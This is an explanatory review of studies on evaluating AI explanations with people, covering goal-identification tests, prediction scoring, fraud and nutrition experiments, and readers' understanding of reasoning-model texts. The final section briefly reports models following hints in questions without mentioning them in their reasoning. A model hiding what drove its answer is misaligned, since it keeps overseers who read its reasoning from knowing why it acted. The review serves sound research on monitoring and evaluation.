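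Some complaints about ratings also apply to tests, since quiz scores depend on the wording and on who takes the quiz. Gyevnar and Towers accept that objective measures will not make studies comparable until researchers share standard tasks. Their stronger point is that ratings don't test whether an explanation is useful. They would still collect ratings to learn whether people are likely to adopt an explanation and whether their confidence matches their performance. *ReShap* (2026) describes a study that combines the two approaches. Participants predict an agent's next action in Atari games and, after watching clips of agents playing, rate their trust in those agents on a 5-point scale.

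### Seven measures in a small grid world

Gyevnar and Towers illustrate their measures with a grid world in which farmers grow crops, skeletons try to kill everyone, and soldiers protect the farmers. The agent controls one soldier. The first four tests in the table suit developers looking for faults, and the last two suit people working alongside an agent. Researchers can also record the seventh measure, how long people take, during any of these tests.

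| Test | What people do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Choose the agent's next move | The soldier will go north to protect a farmer from a skeleton |
| Overall goal | Pick the agent's goal from a list | Protect the farmer, only kill skeletons, or die as soon as possible |
| Sub-goal | Pick the agent's aim for the next few moves | Cross the nearest bridge, or go to the skeletons' cave |
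| Counterfactual change | Find a change that would alter the agent's action | With the farmer three squares closer, the soldier would have time to attack the nearest skeleton |
| Task completion | Work with the agent for a score | A person playing the farmer learns that the soldier is about to cross the bridge, and moves closer to it |
| Conflict | Work with the agent while researchers count clashes | The soldier and farmer stay side by side for safety, so the farmer cannot farm |

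The next-action test is easy to run because researchers only have to record what the agent does. But the answers can be easy to guess, especially if the soldier goes north in most of the test scenes. A correct answer also reveals little about whether someone understands a plan that takes hundreds of moves, because a step north fits both protecting the farmer and hunting the skeleton.

To test whether people can identify an agent's overall goal, researchers train several agents in the same world, each with a different reward. This takes more work but provides an answer key that does not depend on opinion. The key can still be wrong if training went badly, because an agent rewarded for protecting farmers may not have learned to protect them.

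Sub-goals would often be more useful to a developer who wants to know what an agent is doing now. However, researchers have no agreed way to establish an agent's true sub-goal, so they may have to label each scene by hand. The answer key would then depend on their judgement, as it did in the neonatal experiments.

Counterfactual answers are easier to check because researchers can run the agent on the altered scene and see what it does, but finding the smallest change that alters the agent's action can take a lot of computation. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), researchers have so far applied counterfactual explanations of such agents only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

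All of these tests are unreliable when the explanation contains the answer. If an explanation states that the soldier will go north, people can pass the next-action test by repeating it. Naming the goal gives away the answer to the goal test, and a counterfactual explanation usually does the same for a counterfactual question. Researchers may then have to exclude the explanations that would help most in practice. One solution is to explain some scenes and test people on others, much as Shymanski and colleagues removed their explanations before testing people on new Social Security cases.

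Task completion comes closest to real use, but people may do well without the explanation. A person playing the farmer might see the skeleton coming and move without being told why they should. Gyevnar and Towers recommend including a condition without explanations in every study, which would show how much of the score people can achieve unaided. Conflicts matter in real teamwork but are hard to count, because a farmer who stands next to the soldier might be getting in its way or taking cover.

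Response times are easy to record and may indicate how much mental effort an explanation demands, but Gyevnar and Towers call them very noisy. In *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2024) chose not to score speed because they wanted participants to think carefully and did not want to penalise people who like to take in all the information before deciding.

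### Identifying an agent's goal in Ms. Pac-Man

Towers and three co-authors applied the goal test to agents playing the video game Ms. Pac-Man in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025). In the game, the player moves through a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts, and can eat the ghosts for a while after eating an energy pill. They trained four agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible.

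They recruited 100 people online. Each participant saw scenes from the game with an explanation of what the agent was doing, chose its goal from the four options, and rated their confidence in the answer. Everyone answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation:

- a video of the agent playing on from a similar scene in its training
- a graph and written summary of the rewards the agent expected over its next 40 steps
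- a description of the agent's next action
- a heatmap of the parts of the screen that most influenced the next action.

In the table, "confident" answers are those that people marked "confident" or "very confident". The last column shows people's average rating, from 1 to 5, of how well the explanation helped them understand the agent's goal.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Share of answers that were confident | Confident answers that were correct | Rated understanding |
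|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Heatmap | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Guessing would be right 25% of the time, and only the video raised people's accuracy well above that for all four goals. With the expected rewards, people identified the agent that was trying to lose a life about half the time, and the other three agents about 30% of the time. The agent trying to lose a life was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it by the minus signs without understanding anything else about the graph.

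Accuracy on a single goal can also mislead. With the next-action descriptions, people correctly identified the goal of the agent that was trying to survive 46.5% of the time. But the fuller account of the study in Towers's thesis, *Explaining the Future Context of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents’ Decision-Making* (2025), shows that they also chose "survive" 41% of the time when the agent's real goal was to eat dots. Much of their accuracy on the survival goal therefore came from a preference for that answer.

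With the heatmaps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal. Towers and colleagues suggest that people consistently misread the heatmaps because they and the agent treated different parts of the screen as important. The clearest example is the agent trying to lose a life, which people mistook for the dot-eater 37 times and identified correctly only 16 times. But if people had simply guessed, a wrong answer would have been the most common for all four goals about a third of the time, so the overall pattern is weak evidence of consistent misreading.

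### What the ratings got right and wrong

Participants rated their understanding highest with the video, which also produced the highest accuracy. They rated it lowest with the expected rewards, which came second in accuracy, and almost as high with the next-action descriptions as with the video, although accuracy was 24 percentage points lower. They may have judged how clear the explanation was, which is an easier question than the one they were asked. A description such as "move left" is clear even if it reveals almost nothing about the agent's goal.

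People's confidence tracked their accuracy only with the video, where they were right 38% of the time when they felt unconfident, 49% when neutral and 57% when confident. With the heatmaps, they were confident in almost half their answers, but those answers were no better than guesses. The pattern was similar in the curve-sorting experiment, where ratings tracked accuracy best among people whose explanations were fully correct.

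Participants never found out whether their answers were right. If people's ratings depend on feedback, as the curve-sorting and Social Security results suggested, confidence should have predicted accuracy poorly here. Towers does report a correlation of only 0.16 between a person's average confidence and their accuracy. But scores ranged from 1 to 9 out of 16, about as wide a range as luck alone would produce among 100 equally able people, so the low correlation is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems.

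The total time people took predicted accuracy somewhat better, with a correlation of 0.325. Towers and colleagues dismiss this as weak, but among 100 people luck would produce a correlation that strong only about once in 1,000 studies. Slower people did better, whereas SPAM treats quick answers from air traffic controllers as a sign of awareness. The survey had no attention checks, so some participants may have clicked through without reading. People also sped up, from over 30 seconds on the first question to about 15 on the last, but their accuracy stayed much the same, so the times alone could have wrongly suggested that they were learning.

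Towers and colleagues conclude that researchers should not rely on self-report to judge whether people can use an explanation. They describe two earlier studies, by Septon et al. and Huber et al., that also found poor performance alongside high confidence. In *Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions!*, Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan (2026) report that people's usefulness ratings for different kinds of explanation differed between predicting an agent's behaviour and understanding it.

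The evidence that the video is a good explanation is weaker. Towers helped develop both the video and the expected-rewards methods. A clip of an agent chasing ghosts also almost shows the goal directly, so people may have recognised the behaviour without understanding why the agent made a particular move. Recognising the behaviour may be enough for a developer who only wants to know an agent's goal.

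### Scoring how wrong a prediction is

A next-action test usually counts each prediction as right or wrong, however close it was. Koujalgi and colleagues propose a finer score, **Loss in Value**, for agents that assign a number to each possible action according to how well they expect it to turn out. The score for one prediction is:

loss in value = value of the action the agent chose − value of the action the person predicted

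A correct prediction has a loss of zero. In a tank game that Koujalgi and colleagues analysed, an agent had to attack one of four areas. For one decision, it valued them at 31, −28, −284 and −313 points and chose the area worth 31. Suppose two players, Fay and Gus, each make four predictions in situations with these same values, and both get three right. On the fourth, Fay predicts the area worth −28 and Gus predicts the one worth −313.

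| | Accuracy | Loss on the wrong prediction | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fay | 75% | 31 − (−28) = 59 | 14.75 |
| Gus | 75% | 31 − (−313) = 344 | 86 |

Fay and Gus both predicted the wrong action, but Fay picked the agent's second choice, while Gus picked the action it rated worst. Their predictions would get the same score if only accuracy were measured.

The values are the agent's own estimates, so the score may not reflect how much a mistake matters to the person. For example, if a self-driving car's program assigned the same value to braking and swerving, someone who expected it to brake would have a loss of zero when it swerved, even though the difference would matter to a cyclist in the next lane. Researchers also cannot calculate the loss for a program that outputs only its chosen action.

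The measure addresses a weakness of right-or-wrong scoring, which can hardly show whether one explanation works better than another when nearly everyone is wrong or nearly everyone is right. Koujalgi and colleagues had 86 people predict an agent's moves in a version of noughts and crosses with 36 squares, where four in a row wins. Only 10 people got the first prediction right and 3 got each of the next two, but 80 got the fourth, a winning move.

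Partial credit helped only a little in that study. Right-or-wrong scoring showed no significant differences between groups given different explanations. A related score, which counts how far down the agent's ranking a prediction falls, showed a significant difference on the first prediction (p = 0.04), but with four predictions tested, one such result could easily be due to chance.

Koujalgi and colleagues also rescored the tank-game experiment from *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020), in which 124 people predicted the agent's attacks. Anderson and colleagues had found that people who saw two kinds of explanation together sometimes predicted worse than every other group. Under the new scoring, the groups did not differ significantly overall.

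Hamid, Dodge and colleagues (2025), in *Loss in Value*, had more success by examining each prediction separately. They gave 69 people either the original or a revised set of explanations for an agent in a similar game and asked them for 17 predictions. Charts of the losses showed noticeable differences between the groups on six predictions, while right-or-wrong scores showed a difference on only one.

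The revised explanations included a list of the five moves the agent had rated highest on its previous turn. More than a third of the people who saw the list commented that it was useful. It helped on three of the six predictions, when the game continued along the same lines. On the other three, the latest move had changed the course of the game, and people with the list chose its outdated moves significantly more often than people who had never seen it. The favourable comments did not reflect this problem, and scoring predictions only as right or wrong would have missed most of it.

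## Nutrition decisions: when a behavioural test measures the wrong task

In tests like forward simulation, people predict what an AI will do. At work, people more often ask the AI a question, such as whether a payment is fraudulent, and then decide for themselves. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked whether results from a prediction task also hold when people make decisions with an AI's help. They used photographs of meals and a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate.

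### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

In one online experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer for 24 plates. They saw the true fat content of each plate and an explanation from the AI, but not its answer. In another, 102 people answered the question about fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw the answer alone, and 18 had no help.

The explanations came in two formats, and people saw each for half of the plates. One format showed four photos of meals that the AI classed as similar. Buçinca and colleagues call this an inductive explanation because people have to work out the reason from examples. The other format, which they call deductive, listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was wrong about six of the 24 plates, three in each format. On one of these, it mistook apples and beets for avocados and bacon.

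The table compares the two formats on each task. Figures marked "about" are calculated from the published results.

| | Predicting: photos | Predicting: ingredients | Deciding: photos | Deciding: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct overall | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Preferred this format | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
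| Mental demand (1 to 5) | 2.79 | 2.94 | not asked | not asked |

People who predicted the AI's output gave the photos higher ratings for trust and preference, while people who made decisions gave higher ratings to the ingredient lists. A designer who relied on ratings from the prediction task would therefore have chosen the format that decision-makers liked less.

The prediction task showed the formats to be equally good, but people making decisions overruled the AI's mistakes more often with photos. The prediction task therefore missed a difference that mattered, although the accuracy scores did not reverse. A rough calculation from the published statistics suggests that such a contrast between the tasks would rarely arise by chance.

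Ratings from the decision task did not predict performance on that task either. People preferred the ingredient lists to the photos, although they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes with the lists. Their ratings of how well they understood each recommendation did not differ significantly between the formats. Overall scores were close because people did about as well with either format when the AI was right. Out of 12 plates, they averaged about 8.9 correct answers with photos and 8.7 with ingredients.

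Each person saw only three of the AI's mistakes per format, which is a small basis for the main finding about performance. However, Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same main results.

### What each task makes people attend to

Buçinca and colleagues attribute the differences to attention. The prediction task is about the AI, so people had to study its explanations, and they favoured the photos, which they found less demanding. In the decision task, people were asked about the food and could accept the AI's answer without reading the explanation. They may have seen a list of ingredients and assumed that the AI knew its subject.

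This account is plausible but untested. The researchers asked about mental demand only in the prediction task, and they did not report how long people spent on the explanations in either task. Eye tracking could have shown whether decision-makers read the ingredient lists.

People also needed the explanations less for the prediction task than this account assumes. Since participants knew the true fat content, they could have ignored the explanations and given the true answer every time. That would have matched the AI on 18 of the 24 plates, or 75%, which is better than the 64% they averaged. The six plates the AI got wrong were the ones that tested whether people could follow its reasoning. On those, people predicted correctly about 40% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, perhaps because many gave the true answer instead of the AI's.

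In a third study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, did the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the photos and ten found them easier to understand, so their opinions resembled those from the prediction task. If they had shared the online decision-makers' preferences, there would have been only about a 2% chance of eight or more preferring the photos. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that having to talk about the explanations made people examine them more closely. But the in-person participants may have differed from the online ones in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of thinking aloud.

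If the suspicion is right, thinking aloud can change the behaviour researchers want to observe, even when people report their thoughts accurately. Thinking aloud also did not make these participants better judges of the photos. Many said the AI's mistakes were easier to spot with photos, yet they agreed with its mistakes more often when they saw photos.

### Fraud analysts in two experiments

Buçinca and colleagues made the task more realistic, but their participants were still unfamiliar with the AI and were answering questions about pictures. Two experiments in fraud detection went further by using professionals, real transactions and a working AI system. In the earlier one, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), three fraud analysts approved or declined purchases from an online retailer. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the AI's fraud score,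 and finally an explanation of the score as well. Each explanation came from one of three popular methods (LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter) and listed the six facts that had affected the score most.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, brought back the same three analysts for a more realistic version of the earlier study. They reduced the share of fraudulent purchases in the sample from half to 15%, the actual rate among purchases sent for review. Analysts could now pass a doubtful case to a senior colleague, as they did in their normal work. The researchers also added explanations made of random or irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the time of purchase.

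Their most important measure was the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would lose. They estimated that declining an honest $100 purchase costs the retailer $80 on average, counting the chance of losing the customer, while approving a fraudulent one costs $300.

| What analysts saw | Accuracy, 2021 | Accuracy, 2024 | Revenue lost, 2024 | Time per case, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transaction data only | 62% | 77% | 9.5% | 79 seconds |
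| Data and fraud score | 51% | 82% | 8.9% | 51 seconds |
| Data, score and a real explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 seconds |
| Data, score and a random or irrelevant explanation | not tested | 81–83% | 9.0–9.7% | 56–62 seconds |

The fraud score lowered accuracy in the earlier experiment and raised it in the later one. The later gain came from declining fewer honest purchases, not from catching more fraud, so it did not appreciably reduce the revenue lost. Accuracy is a poor guide here because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the analysts were under any condition. That analyst would lose about 13% of possible revenue, more than in any result in the table, assuming that fraudulent and honest purchases had the same average value.

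Amarasinghe and colleagues present their results as a reversal of the earlier conclusions about explanations too. They write that the earlier study found a significant gain in accuracy from explanations. But Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not significant, so neither experiment established that explanations led to more correct decisions. The later experiment added evidence that explanations slowed analysts down, by about 14 seconds per case for TreeInterpreter and 16 for SHAP compared with the score alone.

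The researchers changed several things at once, so it is unclear why the effect of the score reversed. The share of fraud in the sample does not fully explain the reversal. If the analysts had caught fraud and declined honest purchases at their 2024 rates in a sample that was half fraud, the score would still have raised their accuracy, from about 65% to 69%. The fall in the earlier experiment may have been partly chance (p = 0.08), and the analysts had more experience by the later one. With only three analysts, one person's habits could also affect the results, although these were all the analysts available.

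Ratings were again a poor guide to performance. Analysts said they were sure of 12% of their decisions with the data alone and 24% with the score. Adding explanations raised this by more than ten further percentage points but did not improve the decisions. Random and irrelevant explanations lowered their confidence and their ratings of the information, but did not make their decisions significantly worse. Shymanski and colleagues had suggested that people might notice empty explanations if they were experts or saw more than one kind. These analysts did notice, but the explanations they rated higher were no more useful.

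The analysts' opinions were sometimes right. In the earlier experiment, they liked LIME least, and it was also the slowest of the three methods to use. People may find it easier to judge whether a method is slowing them down than whether it is making them more accurate.

### When other people stand in for the users

Professionals are expensive and hard to recruit, so many researchers test explanations on crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching*, wanted to help meta-reviewers, the academics who choose experts to review a research paper. But their participants were 271 crowdworkers, who matched a short summary to one of three news articles. A program scored how similar each article was to the summary. On the hard questions, it gave the right article the top score only a third of the time.

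| Highlighting in the articles | Correct on hard questions | Time per hard question |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.6% | 41.7 seconds |
| SHAP: words that affected the program's score | 35.2% | faster than with none |
| Automatic summary: the article's key sentences | 36.7% | 48.9 seconds |
| Matching: sentences closest in meaning to the summary | 58.6% | 32.9 seconds |

Most people in every group with highlighting called it helpful, including those it had made less accurate. The SHAP highlights may have reduced accuracy because they explained a score that was usually wrong on these questions. The matching highlights pointed to what people needed to check.

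Chen and Talwalkar, who worked on both this study and the later fraud experiment, describe the crowdworker task as a way to narrow down the options before testing them with real users. They planned to try the matching highlights in more realistic peer review. Until someone does, the results provide little evidence about meta-reviewers, who read long technical papers and know the work of many of the candidates. SHAP reduced accuracy among the crowdworkers but not among the fraud analysts. The two studies used different tasks as well as different participants, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered.

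A fairer comparison gives both groups the same task. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) asked 47 trained tutors and 48 crowdworkers to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. Participants received advice from GPT-4, which the researchers arranged to be right 80% of the time.

| | Tutors | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without AI | 70% | 71% |
| Correct with AI | 72% | 76% |
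| Wrong without AI, on cases the AI gets wrong | 52% | 54% |
| Wrong with AI, on cases the AI gets wrong | 70% | 80% |

The crowdworkers did better with AI because they followed it more, including when it was wrong. An evaluation that used only crowdworkers would have overestimated how much the tool helped tutors. The groups' average ages were 39 and 22, so training may not be the only reason they behaved differently. The researchers count every wrong answer on cases the AI got wrong as over-reliance, but both groups got more than half of these cases wrong without any advice. Only the increase in wrong answers after people saw the AI's answer can be due to the AI.

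Several reviews suggest that the problem is common. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends repeating studies with different groups of users. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) notes that some papers consulted only two or three domain experts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure people's use of AI advice, found that about a third of the studies it covered simulated the AI, as Buçinca and colleagues did.

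Researchers have also tried replacing the participants with software. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) describes programs trained to detect fraud from the same information the analysts saw. The programs did no better with one explanation method than another, which matched the analysts' results. This is only weak support for those results, because a test too insensitive to detect any difference would have produced the same match. Such a program can show whether an explanation contains useful information, but not whether a busy analyst will use it.

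Language models simulating users are not yet a substitute for human participants. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) compared models' choices with published data on when people rely on an AI's answer. The best model's estimates of how reliance varied by question subject were off by 8.3 percentage points, compared with an expected 3.5 points for a repeat of the study with people.

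### Is prediction a minimum requirement?

Researchers still use prediction to test understanding. *Rules or Weights?* (2026), for example, uses both forward and counterfactual simulation. The best argument for this is that a prediction test can rule out bad explanations, even if it cannot identify good ones. Baer and colleagues call prediction a "minimal requirement" because explanations that fail to support it in a controlled setting are unlikely to improve decisions in practice.

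When the goal is better decisions, requiring every aid to pass a prediction test first might rule out useful ones. The matching highlights showed which sentences resembled the summary, but not how the program had scored the articles. They would probably have done little to help people predict its scores, yet they raised the accuracy of people's decisions from 46.6% to 58.6% and worked better than any other aid.

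A prediction test also does not show whether people can catch an AI's mistakes, which Speith and colleagues treat as a separate ability. In the nutrition experiment, the AI mistook a plate of churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. Anyone who compared the plate with the AI's example photos could see the mistake. This may be why the photos helped people overrule the AI's mistakes without helping them predict its answers.

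The defence is stronger when the goal is to understand the system itself. If someone has to predict how a hiring program will treat new applicants, an explanation that doesn't help them do so has failed. Even then, a low score counts against the explanation only if the test is sound. The test with the plates of food was not sound, because people could pass it by reading the true answer off the screen.

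### Good decisions without understanding

Testing people on real decisions has the opposite weakness, because people can decide well by accepting whatever the AI recommends. In the nutrition experiment, someone who agreed with every AI answer would have been right 75% of the time without looking at the food, slightly more often than people who read the explanations.

A simple formula separates the two ways of being right on a yes-or-no question:

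accuracy = (share of AI answers that are right × how often people accept them) + (share that are wrong × how often people reject them)

With photos, people accepted 78% of the AI's correct answers and rejected 63% of its wrong ones, so their accuracy was 0.75 × 0.78 + 0.25 × 0.63 = 0.74. The table shows what would happen with a less accurate AI if people accepted correct answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates.

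| | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| People with photos | 74% | 71% |
| People with ingredient lists | 73% | 65% |
| Someone who always agrees | 75% | 50% |

With the more accurate AI, a person who understands nothing scores as well as people who can recognise many of its errors. Their scores differ clearly only when the AI is wrong more often. A study with a very accurate AI may therefore reveal almost nothing about understanding, even if the users and decisions are real.

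*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) gives more direct evidence that people use advice without absorbing the reasons for it. Participants judged which of two meals contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each fact, such as avocados being high in fat, came up in three questions: one to test what participants already knew, one answered with the AI's help, and one to test what they had learned.

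In the first experiment, with 251 people, an AI recommendation and explanation improved decisions, but the people who received them learned no more than people who had no help. The result was the same among 268 people who made their own choice before seeing the AI's. When 221 people saw only the explanation and had to work out the answer themselves, they made better decisions and also learned. A repeat with 300 people confirmed this.

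The AI in these experiments was always right, so people lost nothing by agreeing with it. The final questions also tested knowledge of food, not of the AI. Even so, people who had thought about an explanation should have remembered some of it. Participants had not, and decision accuracy alone would not have revealed this.

A later experiment shows that two kinds of explanation can lead to similar decisions but different amounts of learning. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, had 628 people choose exercises for others, some of them with an AI's advice. Some explanations gave only the reasons for the AI's choice, while others compared it with the choice a person would probably have made. People who read the comparisons became better at doing the task on their own, and their decisions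 with the AI were no less accurate.

Several of these studies scored the cases where the AI was wrong separately from the rest, which identifies people who agree with everything. People who reject everything would get a perfect score on those cases, so researchers also need to measure how often people accept good advice. Someone can do well on both measures and still not understand the system. A dietitian who knew the fat content of every dish could accept all the AI's correct answers and reject all its wrong ones without knowing how it reached any of them.

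## Reading AI reasoning texts and checking AI agents' edits

Some AI models produce explanations in ordinary sentences, which look easier to follow than a heatmap or a list of influential facts. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a **reasoning text** in which it restates the problem, makes plans, calculates and checks its work. Developers train models to do this because it makes their answers more accurate. The text reads like a person thinking aloud, with remarks such as "Wait, is that right?"

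A reasoning text's resemblance to a person thinking aloud can mislead readers. People who think aloud report thoughts they already have, but a model uses everything it has written so far to produce the next word, so the reasoning text is part of its working. A sentence that seems unimportant may therefore change what follows. The text can also omit something that affected the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier tests in which models followed a hint in the question without mentioning it in their reasoning.

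### Picking the sentence that mattered

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether readers can tell which sentences in a reasoning text influence later ones. They used two openly available models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, and 15 school maths problems that both models solved. Eighty people with university degrees each answered the same 50 questions. For each question, they read a reasoning text up to a highlighted target sentence, then chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the model write a different sentence in place of the target. As a hint, they saw how the different sentence would begin.

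People got an average of 29% right, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best score was 48%. Those with a scientific background, more education or more experience of AI did no better. How well people expected to do was also unrelated to their scores (a correlation of −0.09). But the reliability of these scores is only about 0.45, by the formula used earlier for the curve-sorting scores, so the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

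On 25 of the 50 questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer. The paper's introduction and results give the accuracy of these majority answers as 40%. Its abstract gives 42%, which is impossible because it would mean 10.5 correct answers out of 25. If the majority answers were unrelated to the correct ones, ten or more of the 25 would still be right about 7% of the time, so even this result is weak evidence that the majority knew anything.

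The amount of agreement shows that people were not simply guessing. They scored 38% on DeepSeek's texts but only 21% on Qwen's, which is below chance. Readers of Qwen's texts seem to have shared an idea of what mattered that conflicted with the answer key. There were only about 25 questions per model, so a different set could noticeably change both scores.

After excluding extremely fast or slow responses, Levy and colleagues found that people took an average of 52 seconds per question, and that answer time was unrelated to accuracy (p = 0.75). People also sped up from about 81 seconds per question to 43 over the test without becoming less accurate. Levy and colleagues conclude that lack of effort cannot explain the low scores. The times fit that conclusion but do not prove it, because people may have spent longest on the questions they found hardest, which would hide any benefit of extra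 thought.

### How the researchers made the answer key

The neonatal answer key came from expert opinion. Levy and colleagues instead made theirs by intervening on the model:

1. The model solved a problem, and a second model split its reasoning text into sentences.
2. The researchers chose a target sentence, deleted one earlier sentence, left the rest in place and had the model write the target again.
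3. A language model rated how similar the new target was to the original. A rating of 2 or less out of 10 counted as a change in meaning, and 8 or more as no change. The researchers left out the cases in between.
4. They repeated this for every earlier sentence except the one just before the target. Without that sentence, the model would only have written it again.
5. They made each question from one sentence whose deletion changed the target and three whose deletion did not.

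The researchers checked 200 of the similarity ratings by hand and agreed with all of them.

In one question, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out his weekly total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters."

| Option | Earlier sentence | Target after deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| A | "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?" | Same meaning |
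| B | A restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres | Same meaning |
| C | "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." | "So first, maybe I should find ..." |
| D | "First, let's understand the components here." | Same meaning |

The correct answer is C, although B is tempting because it contains the very fact that the target repeats.

### What the key establishes

Deleting B makes no difference because the model can still read the 60 metres in the problem itself, but it may have used B when B was there. If two colleagues both tell a nurse that a baby's oxygen has fallen, removing either one would not change what she does, but it would be odd to conclude that neither influenced her. The deletion test finds sentences that nothing else in the text can replace, so it usually misses restated facts.

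The test also concerns only the next sentence. Without C, the model would probably still have reached the correct total of 540 metres through slightly different steps.

In another question, about buying 16 glasses at a discount, the target sentence was "Wait, is that right?" Most readers chose the sentence that worked out the discounted price. The correct answer was the opening phrase, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model stated the total cost instead of checking its work. Perhaps the phrase sets a tentative tone that makes later checking more likely. Or the model may have been so close to moving on that even a trivial change made it skip the check.

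The second possibility arises from how the model generated its text. Levy and colleagues had it always choose the most probable next word so that random variation could not affect the result, but this can turn a tiny shift in probability into a different sentence. Suppose the model has a 51% chance of checking its work and a 49% chance of moving on, and deleting a phrase reverses those odds. The key would record a change, even though a model that chose randomly by those odds would behave almost as before. If a deletion cut the chance of checking from 95% to 60%, the key would record no change.

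Du and colleagues used a different definition of importance that avoids both the deletion and the single setting. They stopped a reasoning text after each step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer:

importance of a step = share of endings with that answer after the step − share before it

In one geometry problem, a sentence about a possible mistake left the share unchanged, while a similar-sounding one raised it from about 52% to 94%. By this definition, a logically necessary step may have no importance if the model was already almost certain to reach the same answer before that step. Du and colleagues also found fewer important steps in easy problems.

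*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) uses a third kind of key. Its maths problems are artificial, and researchers know in advance which quantities depend on which, so a program can check each step of the reasoning.

The three definitions would probably give three different answers to the sprint question. Deletion gives C, while the method used by Du and colleagues might give none of the four options, because the model finds the problem easy. An answer key based on the logic of the problem would favour B, the only option that contains the length of a sprint. The low scores therefore show that people cannot predict what deleting a sentence will do, not that they misunderstand how the solution works.

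It may not be possible to work out the answers by reading. Du and colleagues used their own answer key to train language models to pick out important steps in a small model's solutions. When the solution was wrong, 55–60% of the steps that the trained models ranked highest were important. When it was right, only 8–16% were, compared with about 2% for steps chosen at random. The study did not test people, and its key was different from the one Levy and colleagues used. But if a program trained on thousands of examples can't find the important steps, a low human score may reflect missing information in the text more than careless reading. Researchers who build a key by intervention could run the same check before they test anyone.

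Levy and colleagues' result is still a useful warning to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning, because their readers often agreed on an account of the text that did not predict the model's behaviour. Their method is also hard to apply to commercial models, since researchers need to edit the reasoning text and have the model continue from it.

Prediction tests don't require a definition of influence. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) describes a test in which people guess a model's answer to a follow-up question, first without the model's explanation and then with it.

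### Ratings of reasoning texts

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati asked people how understandable reasoning texts are in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025). Each person rated one of four kinds of text, with 25 people per kind. DeepSeek-R1's raw reasoning scored 3.46 out of 5 on the statement "I understood the reasoning followed by the model". AI-written summaries of it scored 4.55, and texts produced by a simple program scored 4.56.

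The program only picked out the relevant facts from a passage, so its texts did not record any language model's reasoning. Yet people gave these texts the highest score, 4.86, for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion. As in the Ms. Pac-Man study, people may have been rating how clear the text was.

One test suggests that shorter texts are more informative. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), explanations written for users averaged 135 words and raw reasoning texts averaged 722. Language models predicted another model's behaviour better from the explanations than from the reasoning texts. This result does not show whether people would too.

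Schröppel tested a more structured format in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), where 80 people checked four AI solutions to maths problems, two of them wrong. Some read ordinary step-by-step solutions, and others read solutions split into labelled, self-contained steps with links between them. The second group rated their format significantly easier to use (6.09 against 5.69 out of 7) and more useful (5.83 against 5.43). But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% in the other group. That difference was not significant, and the data make it unlikely that the structured format improves accuracy by more than about five percentage points. The structured solutions were three times as long, and Schröppel suggests that the extra length may have cancelled out the format's advantages.

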